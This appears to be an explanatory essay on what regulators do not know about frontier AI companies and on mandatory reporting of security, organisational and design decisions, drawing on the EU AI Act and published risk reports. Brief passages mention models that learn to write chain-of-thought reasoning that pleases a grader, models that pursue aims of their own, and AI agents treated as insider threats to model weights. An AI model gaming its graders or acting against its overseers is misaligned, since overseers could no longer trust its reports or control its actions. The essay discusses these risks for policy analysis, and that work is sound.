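# What Governments Know About AI Companies, and Mandatory Reporting of Security, Organisational and Design Decisions

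## What regulators do not know about AI companies, and why

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant things that another does not. In AI policy, the phrase mostly refers to the gap between what governments know and what is known by the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require these companies to disclose some information about their models and safety plans. People still disagree about how much more the companies should have to disclose, to whom, and whether a government could use the information to write good rules.

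Anyone with an account can learn a fair amount about a released model by questioning it, running standard tests on it, trying to talk it past its safeguards and reading what its developer has published. None of this reveals how much the model is speeding up work on its successor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addressed that question in an August 2026 risk report, which it wrote in a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the public version the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but placed it short of a doubling. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under two, thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions are compatible, but a regulator whose rule took effect at a doubling would still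 want to have read the private one.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, had much more access. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the same question between August and October 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they saw performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and that they interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, though different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

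A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the unredacted text. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. He said the material was highly commercially sensitive, and conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Anthropic works with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, so the British state has some information about the company. But at that point METR, a small non-profit, had read evidence about the pace of AI research that the legislators who scrutinise the industry had not seen.

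### Security, organisation and design

What a regulator cannot see from outside concerns a company's security, its organisation or the design of its models.

A company's security depends mainly on how well it protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model however they like. Customers who use the model over the internet have no access to the weights. They cannot tell how many employees can copy them, whether anyone would notice a very large file leaving the network, or how long an intruder could go undetected. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, may also have access to company systems. Anthropic's August report included a matter that nobody could have discovered by using Claude, which *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes as "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with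 access to sensitive resources".

Organisation covers who may approve or stop a release, how many people and how much computing power the safety staff get, and what managers knew and when. Some of this is public, because at least a dozen developers have published a safety framework, a written plan for testing models for severe risks and for what the company will do at given danger levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares frameworks, including that of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which scores its models from one to five for risk. A model that scores four needs approval from a business unit's leader, and one that scores five needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Outsiders still cannot tell from this whether any unit leader has ever refused, or whether the committee has enough staff to check what the engineers send it. It is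 even harder for them to find out what managers knew. If a company releases a model despite a flaw its safety team found, the release looks the same from outside as one in which nobody found the flaw.

Design means the training data and methods, what the company optimised the model for, and which safeguards it considered and rejected, with the reasons. Companies are most secretive about these decisions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they make public. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The indicators had changed, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but some companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power used to build its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute were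 among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it was capable or because the questions were in its training data.

These are facts about safety as well as trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes research showing that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, so a regulator who does not know what data was used lacks one of the better clues to what the model might produce. Anthropic's August report also dealt with training methods. According to thezvi, its topics included a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour, and grading pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Under such pressure, a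 model may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader. Rejected safeguards are the hardest decisions for a regulator to detect, because a measure that the company never built leaves no trace in the product.

### Why the gap exists

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) examines when a regulator should let a company argue in a structured document, with evidence, that its system is safe enough (a "safety case"), and when the regulator should set specific rules instead. One condition that favours a safety case is that the company knows much more than the regulator. Buhl, Sett and colleagues judged that frontier AI probably meets this condition, because expertise is concentrated in the companies, developers have more information and get it earlier, and some of what they know is tacit. Evidence also goes out of date quickly, and companies have their own reasons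 not to share what they know.

Developers' biggest information advantage over regulators may be that they learn about a model earlier. A developer builds and tests a model before any customer sees it, and often also uses it in-house, which is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that after a public release, users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses, whether or not the company wants them to. Internal use produces none of these signals, yet internal models are often the ones a regulator would most like to know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that comply with any request and can have permission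 to change code or start training runs. They contrast the oversight of AI with that of nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and of medicines, where a company must submit trial protocols before and during testing. Release triggers most duties under AI laws, which cover internal use inconsistently.

The people who have trained leading AI models work for the companies that paid for the training. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest runs past a billion dollars by 2027. Universities and most governments cannot repeat such an experiment to check the result. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to narrow this gap in expertise, but their staffs are small compared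 with those of the companies they study.

Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person knows and cannot easily write down. An engineer who has watched many training runs may have a good sense of when a test result is too good to trust, or which safeguard will fail first in real use, and may be unable to give a rule for either. Buhl and colleagues note that such knowledge may be hard to convey even where the law requires companies to share information. METR's work at Anthropic supports this to some extent. The assessors had internal data that no regulator routinely receives and talked to the people who produced it, which conveyed more than a standard form would have. METR still describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible readings, with researchers on both sides quite uncertain about what it showed overall.

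The best AI systems also improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Even a regulator who learned everything in January would soon be out of date. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses an internal model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day through February. By March, the assessment may describe a substantially different system. Outside reviews can lag too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Although this was quick for a careful review, it was slow for an early warning, because METR published its judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks after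 the date it covered.

Companies also have their own reasons for secrecy, some of them good. Rivals could profit from details of a training method, which was White's reason for refusing the committee, and thieves could use details of a security system. A less flattering reason is that a company that lists its training data may be giving evidence to the people who own the data. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that secrecy about data can protect intellectual property and security, but can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The same motives affect whether a company that must report will report everything.

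Disclosure will not fill every gap in a regulator's knowledge, because the companies have some of the same gaps. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do or explain why it produces a given output, and no one can yet give a robust numerical assurance that a model will avoid a particular harm. The first of the three problems for regulators in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, including by the developer. A duty to report might, however, give companies a reason to investigate what they do not know.

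### What ignorance does to a rule

Economists split information problems of this sort in two, and the split matters here because each half spoils a rule in its own way.

Hidden information means that the regulator cannot see what kind of firm or model it faces. In an invented example, a regulator oversees ten models. Some are dangerous, each with an expected harm of 50, and the rest are harmless. A safeguard that removes the harm completely costs 10 per model, in the same units. If the regulator could tell the models apart, it would require the safeguard only for the dangerous ones. Because it cannot, it must treat all ten alike. If *p* is the share of dangerous models, requiring the safeguard for every model is worth the cost only when 50*p* is greater than 10, that is, when more than one model in five is dangerous.

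- Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. A general requirement would cost 100 to prevent a harm of 50, so the sensible regulator requires nothing, and a harm of 50 goes ahead that a cost of 10 would have stopped. The rule is too lax.
- Suppose three in ten are dangerous. A general requirement costs 100 and prevents 150, so the regulator imposes it, and seven harmless models carry a cost of 70 for no benefit. The rule is too strict.

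The regulator made no mistake in either case, given what it knew. Knowing which model was which would have been worth 40 in the first case and 70 in the second, so a reporting scheme that cost less than that would have been worthwhile. No real figures of this kind exist for AI, and experts' estimates of *p* differ enormously, which is a large part of why they disagree about how strict the rules should be.

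Hidden action means that the regulator cannot see how much care a firm takes. Suppose a precaution costs a company 10 and prevents an expected harm of 50, but the company would bear only a tenth of that harm because the rest falls on strangers who will never trace it back. The precaution saves the company only 5, so the company has a reason to skip it, and a stronger one if a competitor is skipping it too. The regulator would like to require the precaution but cannot tell whether anyone has taken it. If it accepts companies' assurances, the rule is too lax. If it assumes the worst and demands the most expensive measures from every company, those that were already careful bear extra costs because others were not.

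A regulator that lacks information about a company often regulates what it can see instead, such as a document, a test score or a filter on the public product, and companies direct their effort there. A rule about safeguards on released models, for example, does not cover the unrestricted versions that a company's own researchers use. A rule can therefore address the wrong thing even when every company fully complies with it.

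The two problems need partly different solutions. A truthful report can settle a fact about a model, such as what it could do on a certain day, because that fact doesn't change. Whether a company takes care can change from day to day, and a report on it is also the company's own work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed how well the company was handling the risk that its models pursue aims of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, but the reviewers relied solely on the company's internal report and did not observe its conduct independently.

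### The tools lawmakers use

Most terms in AI regulation name a way of working around one of these problems. A compute threshold addresses hidden information. Outsiders cannot see whether a model is dangerous, so the law uses the amount of computing that went into training it as a proxy. Several American laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is, loosely, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and several of those laws define it as a company that has crossed the threshold.

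In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed training compute as an initial way to identify the models that deserve attention. They said the definition would need refining, because better data and better algorithms can also produce a leading model. Training compute has since become a weaker proxy, because developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

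Safety frameworks and model reports are attempts to address hidden action. A safety framework applies to the whole company, while a model report describes one model's design, tests, risks and safeguards for a regulator or the public. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer must provide a detailed model report when it puts a model on the market. Neither document is much use to a regulator who does not know what it should contain, and this is still unsettled for models used internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) starts from the observation that nobody has made clear which specific facts developers should disclose.

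A prescriptive rule specifies the exact measure a company must take, for instance that no single employee may be able to copy a model's weights. A principle specifies only the goal, such as protecting the weights against theft. Management-based regulation falls between the two and requires the company to make its own risk plan, follow it and document that it has done so. Buhl and colleagues see advantages in specific rules, because outsiders can read them, companies know what is required of them, and an inspector can usually tell whether a company has broken one. But prescriptive rules require more knowledge from the regulator than any other tool, because the regulator has to identify the right measure with less information and expertise than the companies it regulates, and a wrong or outdated rule is slow to change.

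Five views compete on what to do about that.

Supporters of mandatory reporting want companies to tell the regulator about their security, organisation and design now, so that it can learn enough to write precise rules later. Others take a more modest position, close to the laws of California and New York, and would have large developers publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, which are events the law defines as serious enough to require notice to the government. Opponents of mandates think that companies will share more, including near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), if reporting is voluntary and protected by a safe harbour, a legal promise that what they report in good faith will not be used against them, or will be used only in part. Those who put little trust in paperwork want examiners, either officials or accredited outsiders,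 to have the right to inspect a company's records, systems and staff practices. Advocates of liability and insurance would let companies choose their own precautions, since the companies know most about them, and make the companies pay when the precautions fail.

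## The case for mandatory reporting before precise rules

A regulator needs far less knowledge to ask how many people can copy a model's weights than to decide how many should be able to. People who favour mandatory reporting would therefore have regulators ask questions before they write precise rules, and penalise companies that do not answer. The regulator can drop a badly chosen question from the next year's form, and each company will only have done some unnecessary paperwork. By the time anyone notices that a rule was badly chosen, companies will already have spent money complying with it, and it may have left the weights exposed or stopped useful work.

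Anderljung and colleagues made registration and reporting one of three building blocks of regulation, alongside a process for developing safety standards and a way to make companies follow them. They thought governments could start on the standards and reporting immediately. Licensing, the heaviest tool they considered, would follow only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter approaches looked inadequate. They argued for reporting because a regulator who does not understand an industry may pursue the wrong targets, choose remedies that do not work, or cause unintended harm. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the idea came partly from within the industry, although their employers did not necessarily endorse it.

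Anderljung and colleagues also saw a danger in the reports themselves, because a government file on how each company guards its weights would be valuable to thieves. They therefore recommend that officials collect only the information they clearly need, delete it on a fixed schedule and show it to few people.

### Which requirements can be precise now

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that lawmakers should choose between principles and rules for each requirement, rather than for a whole law. A requirement should be a specific rule only if people understand the risk well and know which behaviour reduces it. The case for a specific rule may be stronger if companies need legal certainty, or if their interests differ from the public's, since they would then read a vague duty in their own favour. Lawmakers then have to decide who should write the details,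 which depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose incentives are sound, and whether anyone can supervise the drafters.

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023. They found that reporting suits fairly specific rules. Governments already know roughly which categories of information to request, and many developers already publish model cards, which briefly describe a model. Companies also have reasons to withhold information, so a vague reporting duty would produce answers with little detail. Regulators routinely collect information, and they don't need to leave the drafting to a standards body, where industry may have more influence.

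Requirements for dangerous-capability tests belonged near the abstract end of the range from broad principles to precise rules. In 2024 there were no settled best practices, and a developer's own staff knew best how to draw out a model's full capabilities. A regulator that prescribed a test protocol would probably have written a poor one into law. Requirements for security controls belonged in the middle. These controls depend heavily on technical details that differ between companies, but national security agencies know a lot about protecting secrets from skilled thieves, and much of that knowledge applies to AI companies.

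For most other requirements, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent outsiders would closely monitor how companies apply these principles, governments would urgently hire experts, and rules would follow as good practice became clear. In addition to reporting, they recommend powers of investigation and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

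The plan depends on seven assumptions, which the authors list openly:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
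- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

They concede that relying more on rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. The assumption about judging practices seems the most doubtful, because an official who cannot say what good security consists of may also fail to recognise it. Standard reports would help with this, since it is easier to rank five companies' arrangements side by side than to judge one alone.

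American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing serious accidents. Schuett and colleagues think the comparison is limited because nuclear technology came out of the military, so the first regulators knew more than the industry did. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, which is a reason to collect information before writing rules.

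### Why a plan produces information

Research on other industries explains why a regulator that doesn't yet have precise rules might begin with companies' own plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule by the stage of a company's work at which each applies. A technology-based rule prescribes what the company does, a performance-based rule sets the result it must achieve, and a management-based rule requires it to plan.

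Whether a government should set targets, prescribe methods or require plans depends on how easily it can measure results, how similar the companies are, and how stable their technology is. If results are easy to measure, the government can set a target and let companies find the cheapest way to reach it. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe a method. If neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for requiring plans. Frontier AI seems to fit this third case. Nobody can measure how much a safeguard has reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, a company may never notice that someone has copied its weights, and methods change within months.

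American meat and poultry plants work under a rule of this kind. Each plant must identify the points in its process where contamination could occur, set its own limit for each point, monitor it, and keep records that government inspectors can read. Inspectors can use these records to check each plant and to see which limits different plants chose and how often they exceeded them.

Coglianese and Lazer model the company's decision in two stages. Let *C* be the cost of making a plan and *M* what the company gains by carrying it out, which is negative if the plan costs more than it saves. Let *P*₁ be the expected penalty for not planning and *P*₂ the expected penalty for shelving a plan. A company with a plan carries it out if *M* > −*P*₂. It makes a plan if *E*(*M*) − *C* > −*P*₁, where *E*(*M*) is its estimate of *M* beforehand. An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting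 caught, so reports can raise it by making the regulator more likely to find out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a planned safeguard would cost a company 8 more than it saves and the fine for shelving it is 100. If the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out, the expected penalty is 5 and the company shelves the safeguard. If reports raise the chance to 10%, the expected penalty is 10 and the company builds it.

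A duty to report can change a company's behaviour before anyone in government reads the report. When disclosure rules are meant to make managers pay attention to a problem, Coglianese and Lazer regard them as an elementary form of management-based regulation. A company that has to report how many people can copy its model weights has to count them, and the number may surprise its executives.

### Why companies stay silent

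Some regulators have tried to do without companies' information. In the 1990s, chemists at the US Food and Drug Administration tested cigarettes hundreds of times to find out whether manufacturers were adding nicotine. They found nothing useful, and the agency later learned much more from people inside the industry. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) uses the episode to show how hard it is to reproduce what companies already know. It then uses a simple game-theoretic model to analyse why companies withhold information.

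Suppose two companies, A and B, each have information that would help a regulator tighten the rules. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the silent one gets 0. If both talk, each gets 6. Neither wants to talk if it expects the other to stay silent, so silence is stable. Now suppose B would get 11 by talking alone, perhaps because the new rule would cost A more. B then does better by talking whatever A does. A can foresee this and talks too, since in this version it gets 4 by talking and 0 by staying silent. A ends up with 4 and B with 6, although both would have preferred that they both stay silent.

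Regulators can look for a company in B's position, or create one by rewarding whoever discloses information. In the 1970s, American makers of aerosol products opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the propellants that were damaging the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson, which had developed water-based propellants years before, announced that it would stop using chlorofluorocarbons. This showed officials that a ban was feasible.

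When there is time, Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look first for a company willing to share information, because an order to disclose creates an adversarial relationship that is hard to repair. They would compel disclosure first if a willing source is unlikely or the problem is urgent, and they think compulsion also suits a regulator that wants to confirm a suspicion. Willing sources exist in AI, as Anthropic's cooperation with METR shows.

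For a regulator that wants to write a general standard, mandatory reporting seems decisively better than voluntary reporting. Volunteers tend to be companies with something good to report, and a comparison that leaves out the worst performers will mislead. A legal duty may also make it easier for willing companies to cooperate. Coglianese and colleagues interviewed a former executive of a large retailer whose competitors had retaliated after it cooperated with regulators, in some cases by trying to hold up its building projects. Competitors have much less reason to punish a company for answering questions they must answer too.

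Compulsion also has three weaknesses in their account. Demands for information are politically unpopular. A regulator has to know what to ask, because companies seldom volunteer more than they are asked for. And a regulator can easily tell when a company has sent no report, but will find it very hard to show that a report leaves something out. The US Environmental Protection Agency required companies to hand over their studies of toxic substances. When it later offered to waive penalties for late submissions, companies produced 11,000 studies they had not disclosed, and some blamed unclear instructions.

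An amnesty and clearer wording got results there that the original duty had not. Coglianese and colleagues also found that regulators learn a lot through informal contact, and they warn that complete transparency would make companies less willing to share information with regulators. A reporting law would probably work better if officials could keep parts of the reports confidential and call the engineers who wrote them.

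### From report to rule

The path from a report to a precise rule has six steps: a broad duty, reports on a standard form, a comparison of companies, an attempt to link their practices to incidents, a draft rule, and revision. The example used here is protecting model weights, and all the companies, numbers and events in it are invented.

The legislature first imposes a broad duty on developers to "protect weights adequately" and requires them to report each year on how they do so and on any intrusions. The regulator decides which questions the reports must answer and can change them without new legislation.

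The regulator writes a standard form, and most of the work goes into definitions. A person "can copy the weights" if they have permission or could give themselves permission. If the definition left out the second condition, two companies with identical arrangements might report different numbers, one 60 people and the other 400. Five developers of comparable models send in their answers.

| Developer (invented) | Staff who can copy the weights | Intrusions into systems holding weights, past year | Keeps a log of every copy |
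|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 30 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 0 | No |
| D | 400 | 1 | Yes |
| E | 900 | 3 | Yes |

The regulator has already learned things by comparing the companies that it could not have learned by using their models. Before the reports, it did not know whether companies usually gave this kind of access to 10 people or 1,000. It might have set a limit of 5, which none of the five companies meets, or 1,000, which would have changed nothing. It now knows that two companies build leading models while giving this access to 30 people or fewer. It also knows that Developer C's clean record means less than the others', because C keeps no log that would show a theft.

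To link practices to incidents, the regulator asks D and E how each intrusion happened. In three of the four cases, the intruder used the stolen login of an employee who had access to the weights but did not need it for their job.

The regulator then drafts a rule that lets no more than 50 people at a company copy a model's full weights and requires the company to log every copy. C would have to take this ability away from 10 people, D from 350 and E from 850. E objects that most of its 900 people need to run experiments on the model but don't need to copy it. The regulator had not thought to ask about this. It changes the draft so that any number of staff may use the model through a system that prevents copying.

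Two years later, an intruder reaches one company's weights through an AI agent's account. Nobody had counted the agent, because the limit applied to people. The regulator revises the definition to include any account that can copy the weights, whether a person or a program uses it. Such revisions are a reason to keep the number 50 out of the statute. Schuett and colleagues point out that legislation usually takes the longest to change, and would leave details that need frequent updating to whichever body can change them fastest.

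### How little five companies can prove

In the table, the two developers with the most people who can copy the weights are also the two that had intrusions. This could be chance. There are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so if access had nothing to do with intrusions, the two affected companies would still be the two with the most access one time in ten. If a form asked about 20 different practices, an average of two would match the intrusions this closely by chance even if none affected intrusions, and the regulator might write a rule about either of them.

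The numbers also fit more than one explanation. The five companies had four intrusions and 1,400 people with access, or one intrusion a year for every 350 people. If each person carries the same risk, a company that cut its list from 900 to 50 would go from two or three intrusions a year to one in seven years. But D and E may be bigger and more attractive targets, in which case shorter lists would achieve little. The lack of intrusions at A, B and C doesn't show which explanation is right. Together they have only 100 people with access, so at the same rate they would have an intrusion about once every three and a half years, and a year without one was likely.

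The accounts of how the intruders got in are better evidence than the correlation. They show how a stolen login led to the weights, and removing unnecessary access blocks that route, whatever else made D and E attractive targets. But the reports don't support a limit of 50 over one of 100 or 200. No company in the table falls between 60 and 400, so the exact figure is a judgement about what companies can manage.

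### Too few companies, and too slow?

Critics of reporting can fairly ask how much a regulator would learn from only five companies. Even the 13 that Wan and colleagues scored for transparency would be a small sample. The leading developers may also share a weakness that comparing them would not reveal. If all five let an engineer copy model weights without a colleague's approval, a regulator could not learn from their reports how much requiring that approval would help.

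How much this matters depends on what the regulator wants to know. A single company can show that a measure is feasible. According to Coglianese and colleagues, American road safety officials could write a meaningful standard for tyres only after one manufacturer, Uniroyal, broke with the rest of the industry and submitted its own proposal for rating them. To learn whether a measure works, the regulator can also look at changes within a company. If E cuts its list from 900 people to 50, officials can compare its reports from before and after the cut, though other things will have changed in the meantime. And with only five reports, officials can study each one closely and ask about every incident, which would be impossible with thousands of factories.

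These replies suggest that reports can rule out limits that are absurdly loose or impossible to meet, and can show how particular failures happened. For most new rules that would be better than guessing, although the replies don't show that reports will yield statistical proof.

The complaint about delay is harder to answer. The regulator in the example needs a year to collect reports and perhaps another to draft a rule and consult on it, and frontier models change a great deal in two years. The regulator also learns from intrusions, so some have to happen before it can write a rule. That may be acceptable for a break-in that a company contains, but a government can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which safeguard would have prevented it.

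Supporters of reporting reply that companies need not go unregulated in the meantime. In the example, companies must adequately protect model weights from the first day. Anderljung and colleagues proposed four initial standards to apply until detailed rules exist. Developers would assess their models' dangerous capabilities and how reliably the models can be controlled, let outside experts examine them, base release decisions on the risks found, and repeat the assessment when important new information appears. Some of these practices already had wide support. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deploying a model.

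They also had reasons not to start with detailed rules. Premature regulation could freeze immature practices in place, and its burdens could slow safety research. But a general duty protects the public only as far as a regulator can enforce it. In the first year, before any reports arrive, the regulator has little basis for telling a company that its security is inadequate, and much depends on the company's goodwill.

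How long a government waits before setting precise rules should therefore depend on the subject, and the case for waiting is one of the weaker ones when it comes to access to weights. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2024 that experts had already drafted fairly prescriptive guidance on AI security, partly by drawing on national security expertise. A government could immediately limit access to, say, 200 people, and tighten that loose limit when the reports came in. In the invented example, this would have dealt with D and E two years earlier. The case for reporting first is stronger where no such expertise exists, such as on how to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before a company starts using it internally.

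## What reports on security, organisation and design contain

Governments and researchers have drafted long reporting schemes for AI companies, with questions such as how many people can copy a model's weights. They had to decide both what to ask and who would see each answer.

### Who should see what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report to governments, each other, and independent experts in universities and civil society. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the nine other authors also worked.

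Only governments would learn how a company develops its models. They would receive details of the architecture, the computing power, the collection and filtering of data, the training objectives and the training techniques, for planned training runs as well as finished models. Governments, competitors and experts would all receive information about risks, such as test results, harmful incidents, near misses and signs of dangerous capabilities. They would also learn about the measures against those risks, including technical safeguards, security standards, staff screening, audits and internal reviews.

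Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, a company would tell its competitors more about its security and organisation than about its design. In their list for cybersecurity, only governments receive details of the training datasets, hardware, known software vulnerabilities and data centre locations. Competitors and experts also receive descriptions of encryption, access controls and how the company installs security updates. This makes commercial sense, because a rival could profit from a training method, whereas everyone gains if rivals copy a good access control. But Kolt and colleagues recognise that malicious actors could intercept the reports. Every additional recipient increases that danger. Competitors could probably learn most of what they need from accounts of past break-ins, without a description of each other's current defences.

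The categories also overlap. A new technique for aligning a model is both a safeguard and part of the design, but competitors would see information about safeguards and not about design. Kolt and colleagues give examples but do not define a precise boundary between the categories.

One of their requests would cover the decisions that are hardest to detect from outside. A company describing its internal procedures would have to include "circumstances in which such procedures were not effective or were not adopted", so it would have to report a safeguard it had considered and dropped. Their list for biological risks also covers decisions about whether to train on biology papers that could help someone make a weapon.

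Companies would get some protection in return for reporting. Competitors and experts could receive the more embarrassing reports without the company's name, although the tests described might still identify the company. Only developers that contribute reports would receive any, so no developer could learn from others' accidents while hiding its own. If governments made the scheme mandatory, Kolt and colleagues would add safe harbours from liability, penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors approved by the regulator. They acknowledge that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing rigorously. A safe harbour would reduce that risk, but a company might still prefer not to discover a problem that would delay a release.

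They did not settle when companies should report. Reports could be due a fixed number of days before release, or when a model reaches some level of capability, which is harder to define.

### The design file under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), every company whose model exceeds the EU threshold and is available in the EU must comply unless the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver.

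Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep a technical file, apart from some open-source developers whose models pose no systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, a reproduction of the legal text by a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists what goes into the file:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the training methods and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made";
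- what the company designed the model to optimise for;
- where the data came from, how the company obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how much there was;
- the computing power, training time and energy used.

For a model with systemic risk, the company also describes its testing methods and results, any adversarial testing (in which people try to make the model misbehave), any fine-tuning and alignment work, and how the system's software components fit together.

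The rationale is the most valuable item for a regulator, because outsiders can seldom work out why developers built a model as they did, though they can sometimes estimate how much computing it needed. It is also the easiest item to answer with little detail. The annex requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and does not explicitly require a company to say which alternatives it rejected. For example, a company could truthfully write that it filtered its data to remove low-quality text, and leave out that its safety staff had also wanted to remove papers on virology.

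The Commission doesn't automatically receive this file. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, as amended to July 2026, a company must keep the file up to date and provide it to the AI Office or national authorities "upon request". Officials must keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets. The Commission can also change the list without a new law, and can prescribe how companies measure computing power and energy use so that the figures are comparable. These figures were already the easiest to compare, and no similar method exists for comparing two companies' reasons for a design choice.

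### What companies file without being asked

Most of the information the AI Office receives without asking comes through a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

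That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, applies only to models with systemic risk. The independent experts who chaired its drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Signatories write a safety framework and model reports. A single model report may cover several closely related models.

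Suppose a company tells the Commission on 3 August that it has a model above the threshold, and plans to release it on 1 September. It must complete its framework by 18 August, two weeks before the release, and then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The model report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report by that day and the full one by 22 September, 15 business days later. It must then update the report at least every six months for as long as the model is among its most capable on the market, with exceptions for a model that has not changed or that the company is about to replace.

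The interim report contains the company's reasons for releasing the model, but the company can leave the test results until the full report. In this example, officials might first see the company's reasons for thinking the model is safe on the day it is released to the public, and see the evidence three weeks later. The report can help them supervise the model and prepare for the next one, but it gives them little chance to stop a release.

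The Safety & Security Chapter requires the company to explain in its full report why the risks are acceptable. The report must include all test results relevant to those risks and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company also compares the risks when its safeguards are in place with the risks when testers bring out the model's full abilities. It describes how it has used the model, including to build or oversee other models, and outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

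The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This may be the most useful line in the report, because an official can later check whether those conditions have arisen. A company might write, for example, that its justification would fail if the model became able to work unsupervised for more than a day.

The report covers design more briefly. It has to give only a "high-level description" of the architecture, training method and data, and of how they differ from those of the company's other models. The detailed choices and the reasons for them stay in the technical file until someone asks for it.

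### Security commitments

A signatory must first say which attackers it is defending its models against. These must include insiders and capable outsiders without state backing. The code describes such outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It counts AI models among possible insiders, so a signatory has to consider an AI agent's account as well as an employee's. The company must also add any other attackers it expects, which for the best models would presumably include foreign intelligence services.

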